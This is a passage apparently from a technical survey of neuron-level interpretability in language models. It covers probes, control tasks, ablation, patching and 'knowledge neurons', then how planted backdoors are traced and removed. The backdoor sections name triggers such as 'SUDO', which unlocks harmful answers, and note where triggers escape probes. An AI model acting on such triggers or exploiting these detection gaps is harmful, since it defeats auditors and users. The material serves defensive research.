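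The number of neurons needed to detect a concept varied widely. Compound words required combinations of polysemantic neurons in early layers, while the language or programming language of a whole text often had its own neuron in the middle layers. One neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, but there were exceptions. For example, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, and so needs more neurons to detect capitalized words in general.

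A good score for a small k can have several explanations. If one neuron predicts "is an athlete" badly and five predict it well, the five may be polysemantic neurons that encode the concept jointly, or each may represent a different sport. A good score for a single neuron can also be misleading. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its firings were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the probing data to affect the score.

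In more recent studies, a "sparse" set can be anything from one neuron to tens of thousands. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched for single neurons that stand for one person, place or thing, using 200 well-known entities. It found the clearest cases in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker, less consistent results in the other models. According to *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of feed-forward neurons predict when a model will make things up. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of a model's safety behaviour. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has about 524,000 neurons, those shares would be roughly 500 and 26,000 neurons.

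The choice of unit also affects these counts. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer units when they used hidden neurons instead of layer outputs, so BERT's count of 35 may be partly due to the use of layer outputs.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe is trained on labelled data. In Dalvi and colleagues' English data, giving each word its most common part of speech was correct 91.6% of the time, only about two points below their probe. A probe could therefore do nearly as well by identifying each word from its activations and memorising the word's usual label, even if the activations contained nothing about grammar.

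Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to measure this ability to memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might be tag 17 wherever it appeared. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

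| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way to keep such probes simple, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

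A weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on them depends partly on the model under study. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on the control task, making it the least selective by this measure, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Such labels are easier to memorise when the model's activations make words easy to identify. Hewitt and Liang suggest much the same explanation for the difference between ELMo's layers.

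Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a baseline for judging probes. The control has to account for the shortcut a probe might take, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

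### A good probe, a good ranking and a neuron that matters

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two further problems with this line of work. First, researchers usually tested a ranking by giving its top neurons to the same probe that had produced it, so high accuracy could reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. Second, a good ranking shows only where information is present, which may not be where the model uses it.

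To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, they tested each of seven neuron rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. Three rankings came from the weights of a linear probe, the greedy search with a Gaussian probe, and the difference of means, which needs no probe. Three more were the same rankings in reverse, and the seventh was random. Each probe used the top k neurons of a ranking, with k up to 150. They ran this in 156 settings, each a combination of language, grammatical property and layer, covering nine languages, 13 properties and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. The neurons were again the 768 outputs of a layer.

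In almost half of the settings, every normal ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own top-ranked neurons. In the rest, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it even when using the lowest-ranked neurons. Anyone who tested each probe only with its own ranking would have drawn conclusions about the neurons from differences between the probes.

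The Gaussian probe's high accuracy came partly from memorising words, since the linear probe was more selective in every setting once k was large enough. But the Gaussian ranking was better for small sets of neurons, even when the linear probe used them. For larger sets, the linear probe did better with its own ranking.

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top k neurons in each ranking and checked which word the model then predicted. In most settings, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without affecting the output. Once they had zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

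Moving the neurons towards the values typical of another label worked much better. To turn present tense into past, for example, they changed each chosen neuron's value h as follows:

new h = h + α × (mean for past − mean for present)

The factor α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and shrank towards 0 down the ranking. A change counted as a success only if the model predicted another form of the same word, such as "made" instead of "makes", but not "prepared". Moving the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, ranked by difference of means, succeeded for 37% of words, while zeroing the same neurons succeeded for none.

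The next table gives the success rate in layer 12 at the point where adding more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
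| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

The difference of means did best in most settings, although it had usually been the weakest of the three in the probing tests. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as the difference of means, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the difference of means tends to pick neurons that the model uses, including some that it uses for other purposes.

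However, the intervention gives an advantage to ranking neurons by their difference of means. It moves each neuron in proportion to that difference, so for a given number of neurons, this ranking produces the largest total change. The linear ranking usually overlapped with it more than the Gaussian ranking did, which could partly explain why the linear ranking outperformed the Gaussian one. A fairer comparison would move every set of neurons by the same total distance. Still, the experiments show that a ranking's success with a probe is a poor predictor of the effect of changing those neurons.

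### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a neuron. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed one French neuron in their smallest model, the model's prediction error (loss) on French text rose by 8%, while its loss on other languages barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Both neurons detect French well, but the larger model hardly depends on any single French neuron.

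Zeroing a neuron can also have little effect because the model has a backup, meaning another neuron that is enough to produce the same answer. To find such cases, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) zeroed neurons one by one, then zeroed those that had made little difference in pairs. Zeroing some of these pairs significantly reduced the probability of the right answer. The search covered only neurons that another method had already linked to a fact. BERT base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, which form about 679 million pairs, and a backup may involve more than two neurons.

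Zero may also be a value that the neuron rarely takes. The damage could then come from giving later layers an unusual input, not from removing information. Activation patching avoids this by using a value from another run. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version by Meng and colleagues. The experimenter first runs the model on "The capital of Canada is" and stores its internal values. The experimenter then runs the model again, adding enough random noise to the vectors for "Canada" to make it answer wrongly. Finally, the experimenter repeats the noisy run with one internal value restored from the first run and checks whether the model answers "Ottawa" again.

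Restoring a clean value in the noisy run tests whether that value is enough to bring back the answer, given everything else in that run. Copying a noisy value into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on the clean value it replaces. The results differ when two neurons are redundant, because restoring either one could bring back the answer, while corrupting only one would leave the answer unchanged.

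*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* combined both kinds of evidence for single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying an entity's neuron by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and recalled facts about other entities almost as well as before. Activating the neuron at a placeholder word, with no name in the prompt, in many cases let the model recall facts about the matching entity. Activating the wrong entity's neuron worked less well. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons than a probe could provide, though they were less consistent in the other models.

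### Gradient attribution

Testing every neuron separately takes at least one run per neuron for each prompt. Gradient attribution estimates the effects of many neurons together from the slope of the output. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used a version called integrated gradients. Let v be the neuron's actual value on a prompt, P(u) the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value u, and P′ the slope of P:

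attribution = v × ∫₀¹ P′(αv) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's value goes from zero to its actual value, and the integral averages the slope along the way. The slope at the actual value alone could miss the neuron's effect. Suppose the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as the neuron's value goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.9 up to the actual value of 3. The slope at 3 is zero, but the attribution is 0.7.

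For a single neuron, the integral equals P(v) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron, so the attribution misses redundant neurons just as ablation does. Dai and colleagues replaced the integral with an average over 20 steps. Their search took about 13 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling each of BERT's neurons separately would have taken 6.6 million passes through the model, so the search must have scaled many neurons together. The scores therefore only approximate the effect of zeroing each neuron on its own.

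### The case of knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues used this score to look for neurons in BERT that express particular facts. They represented a fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and gave the model several differently worded prompts with the answer left blank. For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose attribution was at least a fifth of the highest. To remove neurons that respond to the wording, they then discarded those that appeared in fewer than about 70% of the prompts for the same fact.

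Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" for each of 27,738 facts. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. The number per fact is small partly because they adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five.

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing the same number of neurons chosen for high activation had almost no effect, lowering the probability by 1.5% when they were zeroed and by 1.3% when they were doubled. Attribution was far better than activation at finding neurons that influence the answer. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the output weights of about four neurons. The new answer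 became the model's first choice in 34% of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons instead.

These results show that the neurons influence the answer, but the name "knowledge neuron" suggests that they store the fact. Niu and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". They found the plural neuron with every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Both neurons were in the same upper layers as those for facts, and the method identified them just as clearly. If the method works as well for grammar as for facts, its success is no special evidence that the neurons it finds store facts.

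Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. That word is grammatical before a singular noun but usually appears before plurals, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule. Editing the neurons rarely changed which word the model preferred. In the test of "this", "that", "these" and "those", it reduced the share of sentences where BERT preferred the correct word from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which the method's edits succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

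Even a successful edit may change a model's response to one wording of a fact without changing everything that follows from the fact. Niu and colleagues used a stronger method, which changes a feed-forward layer's weights, to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

*Darkness Visible* (2026) makes a more radical criticism. It repeated the attribution search on 20 prompts in one layer and found many of the same neurons for nearly all of them, whether the answer was Paris, Jupiter or the symbol for gold. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that the paper had already identified as routing neurons, which control how other information reaches the output, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points, although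 it would be expected to lower it if those neurons stored the answer. According to the paper, these neurons promote common function words, and removing them allows the fact, which comes from the attention blocks, to reach the output.

This is good evidence that a high attribution doesn't show that a neuron stores knowledge, but it comes from one layer and 20 prompts. It also conflicts with Dai and colleagues' finding that unrelated facts share almost no neurons, so it doesn't show that all their neurons do routing. The attribution approximates the effect of zeroing one neuron, so the rise in probability may come from interactions among the 20 neurons. This is a reason to ablate a set of neurons together before making claims about the set. The method is still in use. For example, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to neurons connected with social bias.

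### What each result supports

The tests justify different statements about a neuron, all of them limited to the kind of text on which the researchers ran them.

| Result | What one can say | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight in a selective linear probe | The neuron helps to predict the concept | The model ignores it, or low-ranked neurons carry the same information |
| Place in the best set of k neurons | These neurons together are enough to predict the concept | Another set does as well, or the neurons also respond to something rare |
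| High gradient attribution | The neuron probably affects this output | Its effect changes or reverses when other neurons change too |
| Zeroing it harms only this concept | The output depends on the neuron | It passes on or controls information that comes from elsewhere |
| Zeroing it has no effect | The model can do without it while the rest is intact | Another neuron takes over |
| Restoring its value brings back the answer | The value is enough in that context | Other neurons could do the same |

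The evidence indicates that BERT's plural neuron raises the probability of plural determiners and of words that often come before plural nouns. The model still chose the right word in about 95% of sentences after the edit, so the evidence does not support the claim that BERT stores grammatical number in that neuron.

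## Where a known trigger is found inside a model

Anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can treat it as a concept with exact labels that need no manual annotation. A prompt with the trigger appended is a positive example, and the same prompt without it is a negative one. Probes, patching and ablation then work as they do for any other concept, and researchers have used them to trace the trigger's effect from the input to the payload.

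The most detailed work uses Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters from the French research institute Inria. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" an English text continues in French, and after "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" it continues in German. The success rate of these triggers is as high as 99%. Software can identify the output language, so researchers can test for the switch on many prompts without generating harmful text.

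### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the triggers work through the parts of the model that normally set the output language. They looked at attention heads, the units inside an attention block that each move information between positions in their own way. The 8B model has 1,024 attention heads.

To find the trigger heads, they compared English passages followed by the real trigger with the same passages followed by a fake one, a made-up Latin phrase with the same number of tokens. They patched each head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French or German continuation became. To find the ordinary language heads, they left out the triggers and patched from runs on French, German, Italian or Spanish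 passages into runs on the English versions. They then compared the top ten heads from each search:

Jaccard index = X / (20 − X)

Here X is the number of heads that appear on both lists. For a trigger and its own language, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning the lists shared three to six heads. Two random lists have an expected index below 0.01. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, relied on many of the same heads as French and German, so the shared heads are not a by-product of planting the backdoors.

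Evidence that the models depend on these heads comes mainly from German. Ablating the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict at all three sizes, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. Ablation had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much French have other ways of producing it.

Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, usually at the trigger's last token. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception, with the information reaching the last token only around layer 12. But in the 8B model, most of the heads with large patching effects are in the upper third of the layers. The overlap is therefore mostly evidence about how the model sets the output language, well after it has recognised the trigger. Ranking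 heads by their effect on the output could easily miss those that each contribute a little to recognising the trigger.

### The route through the 8B model

The French trigger does enter the 8B model through many weak heads, according to Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The trigger's three words make up nine tokens. The experimenters patched values from triggered runs into runs where random noise replaced these tokens, and measured the result as

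recovery = 100% × (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_triggered − D_corrupted)

where D is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger at the position of its last token. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. The heads had almost no effect when the trigger's nine tokens came in random order, but the order of its three words mattered much less. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, about 96% of the time in four other orders, and 70% of the time when reversed. Labels that mark only the exact phrase would therefore be wrong for some inputs that activate the backdoor.

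From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at that one position in the residual stream. Corrupting the position at any of the layers tested removed nearly all of the effect, but could also make the output incoherent. Probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into French, and restoring only the MLP's output recovered about 62% of the effect.

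Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent the trigger in a direction perpendicular to the one for French. Their probe results support only the weaker claim that a classifier trained on ordinary sentences doesn't identify the signal as French. Testing the angle directly requires a stable French direction, but the one they computed from 30 sentence pairs was consistent only in layers 0 to 5. Even the weaker claim means that a defender who looks for signs of the payload in the middle layers could miss the trigger.

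The noise could have distorted the results, because it made the model write gibberish in 6 of 10 sampled cases. The experimenters repeated the main tests with common English words instead of noise. Recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, but from layer 7 onwards the two sets of results agreed to within about three percentage points.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that carry its effect

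A search with trigger labels easily finds the signal that a probe trained on language labels misses. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models and looked for features that fire on the trigger's last token. Their negative examples were 10,000 ordinary translation requests and about 100 million tokens of pre-training text. The translation requests help exclude features that fire whenever the model is about to write French or German.

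They called a feature a detector if it had a high F1 on this task. They called it a causal handle only if it changed the output in one of two tests:

- **Removal.** They replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's rebuilt version, set the candidate features to zero, and checked whether triggered prompts still switched language. The test counted only if at least half of the prompts still switched when the rebuild left every feature in place.
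- **Addition.** They added a feature's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without the trigger, and checked whether the model switched language anyway.

They ran the tests on the attention block's output, the MLP's output and the residual stream after the layer. The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, from four autoencoders for each of these.

| Trigger | Where the features are | Best F1 | Language switch after addition | Fall in switching after removal |
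|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Each of the six searches found a near-perfect detector, but only features in the residual stream had much effect on the output. In the best French case, removing the features lowered the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Removing just one of them lowered it by 67 percentage points.

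The route Kulumba and colleagues traced explains the difference. By layer 15, the signal has been in the residual stream for about eight layers. The attention block and the MLP both read from the stream, so their outputs change reliably when the signal is present. A feature in either output can therefore detect the trigger perfectly. But deleting part of one layer's output leaves the signal in the stream, where later layers can still read it.

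Features near the output fail for a different reason. Antoun and colleagues interpret them as traces of a language choice that the model has already made. At layer 31, after the last MLP, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, with a precision of 19%, and mostly promoted common French words. Gradient attribution ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. Adding it to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time, and when it and two others were removed, the rate of French rose from 71% to 77%.

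Removing features that detect the trigger poorly can also change the model's output. At layer 26, with autoencoders trained on the ordinary pre-training mixture, no feature detected the German trigger with an F1 above 0.27, yet removing the best candidates lowered the rate of German by up to 62 points. The experiments could not show how common this is, because they covered only the ten features with the highest F1 from each autoencoder, and only those with an F1 above 0.05. A feature for French in general would fire on millions of the control tokens, so its F1 would be far below the cutoff.

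Suppressing the switch was also easier than inducing it, especially for German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data, but their own results count against that explanation. One feature from the autoencoders they trained on text without triggers switched the model to German on 93% of clean English prompts. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, so the failures probably depend on which directions an autoencoder learns. The French result also varied between autoencoders. A residual-stream autoencoder with four times as many features had an equally good detector, but addition produced French only 4% of the time.

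In the autoencoder that gave the best French result, the French and German triggers had the same top detector, so something else must determine which language the model writes. The two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers of the 8B model where a comparison was possible. The 1B model had no shared detectors.

The autoencoders trained without triggers come closest to an inspector's situation, but at layer 15, the ones that could induce a language switch lost the trigger's signal when they reconstructed the activations. French continuations fell to 16% and German ones to 0% before the experimenters had removed any features. Even with these autoencoders, the experimenters needed triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

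### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

An attacker is more likely to fine-tune an existing model than to train one from scratch. Yu, Zhou and colleagues studied this case in *Backdoor Attribution* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples each, a tenth of them poisoned, to install one of three backdoors. The backdoors make the model label world news as sport, give a fixed refusal after "Current year: 2024", or answer harmful requests that contain "SUDO".

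Their probes distinguished triggered from clean prompts with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. This is weak evidence about the backdoor, because the trigger appears in the prompt's text, and a probe might detect a phrase equally well if it had no effect on the model.

Their search for attention heads is more informative. For each head they computed its average output on triggered prompts at the last token, ā. They then put ā in place of the head's output a on a clean prompt x and measured how much more likely the payload y became:

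effect = P(y | x, a = ā)^(1/|y|) − P(y | x)^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the payload, and the exponent turns the probability of the whole payload into an average per token. They ranked the heads by this effect and set the top 32 (about 3%) to zero. They also summed the average outputs of these heads to get a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the residual stream on triggered prompts or added to it on clean ones. The table gives the attack success rate in each case, with the vector applied at the layer where it worked best.

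| Model and backdoor | Trigger, no change | Trigger, 32 heads at zero | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, wrong label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2, harmful answers | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
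| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

The abstract's claim that ablating about 3% of heads lowers attack success by over 90% holds in only two of the six cases. The vector is more reliable, and vectors made from random heads had very little effect.

Even these numbers overstate how well the fixed refusal could be removed, because the attack success rate for that backdoor counts only one exact sentence. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the experiments and had a language model grade the answers. With 32 of Llama 2's heads set to zero, the exact sentence appeared in about 65% of answers, but about 99% were still refusals, many of them beginning "We are sorry". Subtracting the vector restored only 46% of the good answers expected from Llama 2 without the trigger, and 28% of those expected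 from Qwen2.5. Ablating heads also made both models refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger. The post tested only this backdoor, so the results for the other two may be more reliable.

### Is a backdoor an isolated circuit?

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that carries out one task. The strongest case that a backdoor has its own circuit comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave every unit in a fine-tuned model a switch and used gradient descent to learn which switches to turn off. They trained one set of switches to remove the backdoor while preserving normal behaviour, and a second set to preserve the backdoor and little else.

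In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a fixed-refusal backdoor, turning off 0.42% of the units lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on the kind of prompts used for training, and to 0.4% on other prompts. Accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. Answers to triggered prompts became about as similar to the reference answers as the model's answers were before the backdoor was added, so turning off the units doesn't seem to have replaced one refusal with another.

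Yu, Fu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities, but their overlap figures do not support this. The circuit that can run the backdoor on its own contains about 1.7% of the model's units. The cleaned model keeps 99.58% of the units, and the units it shares with that circuit also make up about 1.7% of the total. A random set of the same size as the circuit would share 1.69%. Nearly all of the backdoor's circuit therefore lies inside the cleaned model, and few if any of the units whose removal disables the backdoor belong to that circuit.

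A backdoor can thus be easy to disable even if it is not built from separate parts, which is consistent with the Gaperon results. Removing a few residual-stream features stops most language switches, although the trigger works through heads and a final MLP that also handle ordinary French and German. The early step that recognises the phrase seems to be the most specialised part, while the later steps are largely shared. This interpretation is based on one model family, and the studies did not test whether the early heads have other uses.

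How concentrated a backdoor is also varies with its payload and how the attacker installed it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disabling the selective attention of a single head in the most important layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, whereas no early head in Gaperon accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. *ToxScreen* (2026) removed half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers from backdoored models. The success rate of a backdoor that suppresses refusals fell from 21% to 10% and 7% respectively, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that changes sentiment persisted, and sometimes grew stronger, as the rest of the model deteriorated. Training on a few hundred examples of one narrow behaviour may well produce a more compact backdoor than scattering triggers through pre-training data, but no study here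 installed the same backdoor both ways.

### How much of this concerns single neurons

Very little of this evidence is about single hidden neurons. An attention head outputs a whole vector, and a sparse-autoencoder feature in the residual stream is a direction across thousands of entries. Even the MLP features in *LLM Forensics* come from the layer's output, not its hidden units. An earlier study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), found that MLPs mattered most for the backdoor, but it examined whole modules rather than single neurons.

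*SafeSeek* comes closest to tracing a backdoor to individual neurons. It defines a neuron as any single output of a weight matrix, including outputs in the attention blocks. Its experiments show that a set of 0.42% of Llama-3.1-8B's units, which is at least a couple of thousand, is enough to disable the backdoor, but they don't show what any one unit in the set does.

The obvious place to look for single neurons in Gaperon is the last MLP of the 8B model, because patching its output recovers most of the French trigger's effect. Kulumba and colleagues patched the whole output, which doesn't show how much each neuron contributes. Some of the layer's hidden neurons may produce most of the effect, but they probably promote French words in general, since the same layer handles ordinary French. Such a neuron would have high coverage of the trigger and very low precision. An attacker can also deliberately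 put a backdoor into individual neurons, as *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) does, so the scarcity of single-neuron results for trained backdoors doesn't generalize to all backdoors.

### What a language switch leaves open

Gaperon writes French all the time, so its trigger only has to select an ability already in use. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests has to overcome training that normally prevents those answers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined such backdoors in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the trigger makes the model process harmful requests as if they were benign. That would change how the model represents the request, which may happen in different parts of the model from a change in output language. The backdoor might also reuse existing parts, since the model already distinguishes harmful requests from benign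 ones. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way as Gaperon's trigger.

The same work found that trigger words other than the one used in training also activated the backdoors. For these models, a search with labels for the original word would describe only part of what activates the payload.

Harmful payloads can also be harder to measure. When a trigger switches the output from English to French, the first token changes, so a single forward pass is enough to see the effect of patching a head. A model with the sleeper-agent backdoor for insecure code may write the same first lines with and without the trigger and add the security hole only much later. Researchers running patching experiments would then need to score the whole program or know in advance at which token the two versions diverge.

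## Why these methods need to know the concept in advance

The researchers who traced the Gaperon triggers began with prompts that contained them. An auditor, someone checking a suspect model for an unknown backdoor, has no such prompts. A short argument suggests that co-occurrence scores and supervised probes are then of no use:

1. Every co-occurrence score and every supervised probe takes a label vector as one of its inputs.
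2. Nobody can write a label vector for a concept that they can neither state nor recognise.
3. Labels can separate one neuron from another only if the corpus contains at least one case of the concept.
4. The auditor can't state the trigger, and an ordinary corpus probably doesn't contain it.

It follows that these methods cannot rank neurons by how well they match the trigger.

Nearly every score that Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed uses a label vector. Sajjad and colleagues call the need for labelled data a major limitation of probes because it restricts the analysis to concepts that someone has already defined or annotated.

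An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't find it just by writing labels for every phrase in the corpus and ranking the neurons for each one. Some neuron will rank first for almost any phrase, so the auditor would still have to run the model on each phrase to see whether it is a trigger.

### How often an unknown trigger turns up

Suppose the attacker draws three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible sequences, and a corpus of a billion tokens has room for about a billion of them. The expected number of times the trigger appears is therefore

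10⁹ / (1.25 × 10¹⁴) = 0.000008

This average holds for any corpus of that size, even if some sequences appear much more often than others, because the attacker is equally likely to pick any sequence. With ten trillion tokens, the average would still be only 0.08. It depends strongly on the length of the trigger.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Expected appearances in a billion tokens |
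|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 0.000008 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00000000016 |

Real attackers don't have to choose triggers at random. "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024" both occur in ordinary text, so a large corpus may well contain them. If it does, the auditor's only problem is that nobody has marked which texts contain them. An attacker has some reason to avoid common phrases, since they would set off the backdoor by accident, but the argument is clearly weaker when the trigger is present but unmarked than when it is absent.

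### Scores without a single positive example

If the trigger is absent from the data, its label vector is all zeros. No neuron can have any hits, so intersection over union, F1 and precision are zero for every neuron that fires. Correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the labels, which is zero. The difference of means and AUC both need at least one item with the trigger. A probe can get every item right by always predicting "absent" without using any neuron, so a penalty on its weights pushes them all to zero.

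The activation vectors don't help either. A neuron that responds only to the trigger never fires on the corpus, so it looks like a dead neuron, which doesn't fire on any input. Some models have many neurons that look dead. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran Meta's OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, code and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons (more than 25,000 per layer) never fired. They point out that such neurons may be impossible to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data.

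The silent neurons were all in the first half of the network, where many of the active neurons respond only to a particular token or short phrase. A neuron reserved for a trigger would not stand out there. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that each detected a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word.

A reserved neuron is harder to spot in newer models because their gated neurons rarely have an activation of exactly zero. A backdoor may also have no reserved neuron. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, many weak attention heads together detected the French trigger.

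### Methods that use a corpus but no labels

Several kinds of neuron analysis use something else in place of concept labels, so the argument doesn't rule them out.

| Method | What takes the place of labels | Could it expose a trigger that the corpus lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a neuron's strongest inputs | A person who looks for a common pattern | No |
| Automatic explanations | A language model that looks for the pattern | No |
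| Matching neurons across models | The neurons of other models | No |
| Grouping neurons | Other neurons that are active or influential on the same text | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | How accurately the network rebuilds the activations | Only if the trigger uses features learned from other text |
| Generating inputs | The neuron's own activation, or the payload | In principle |
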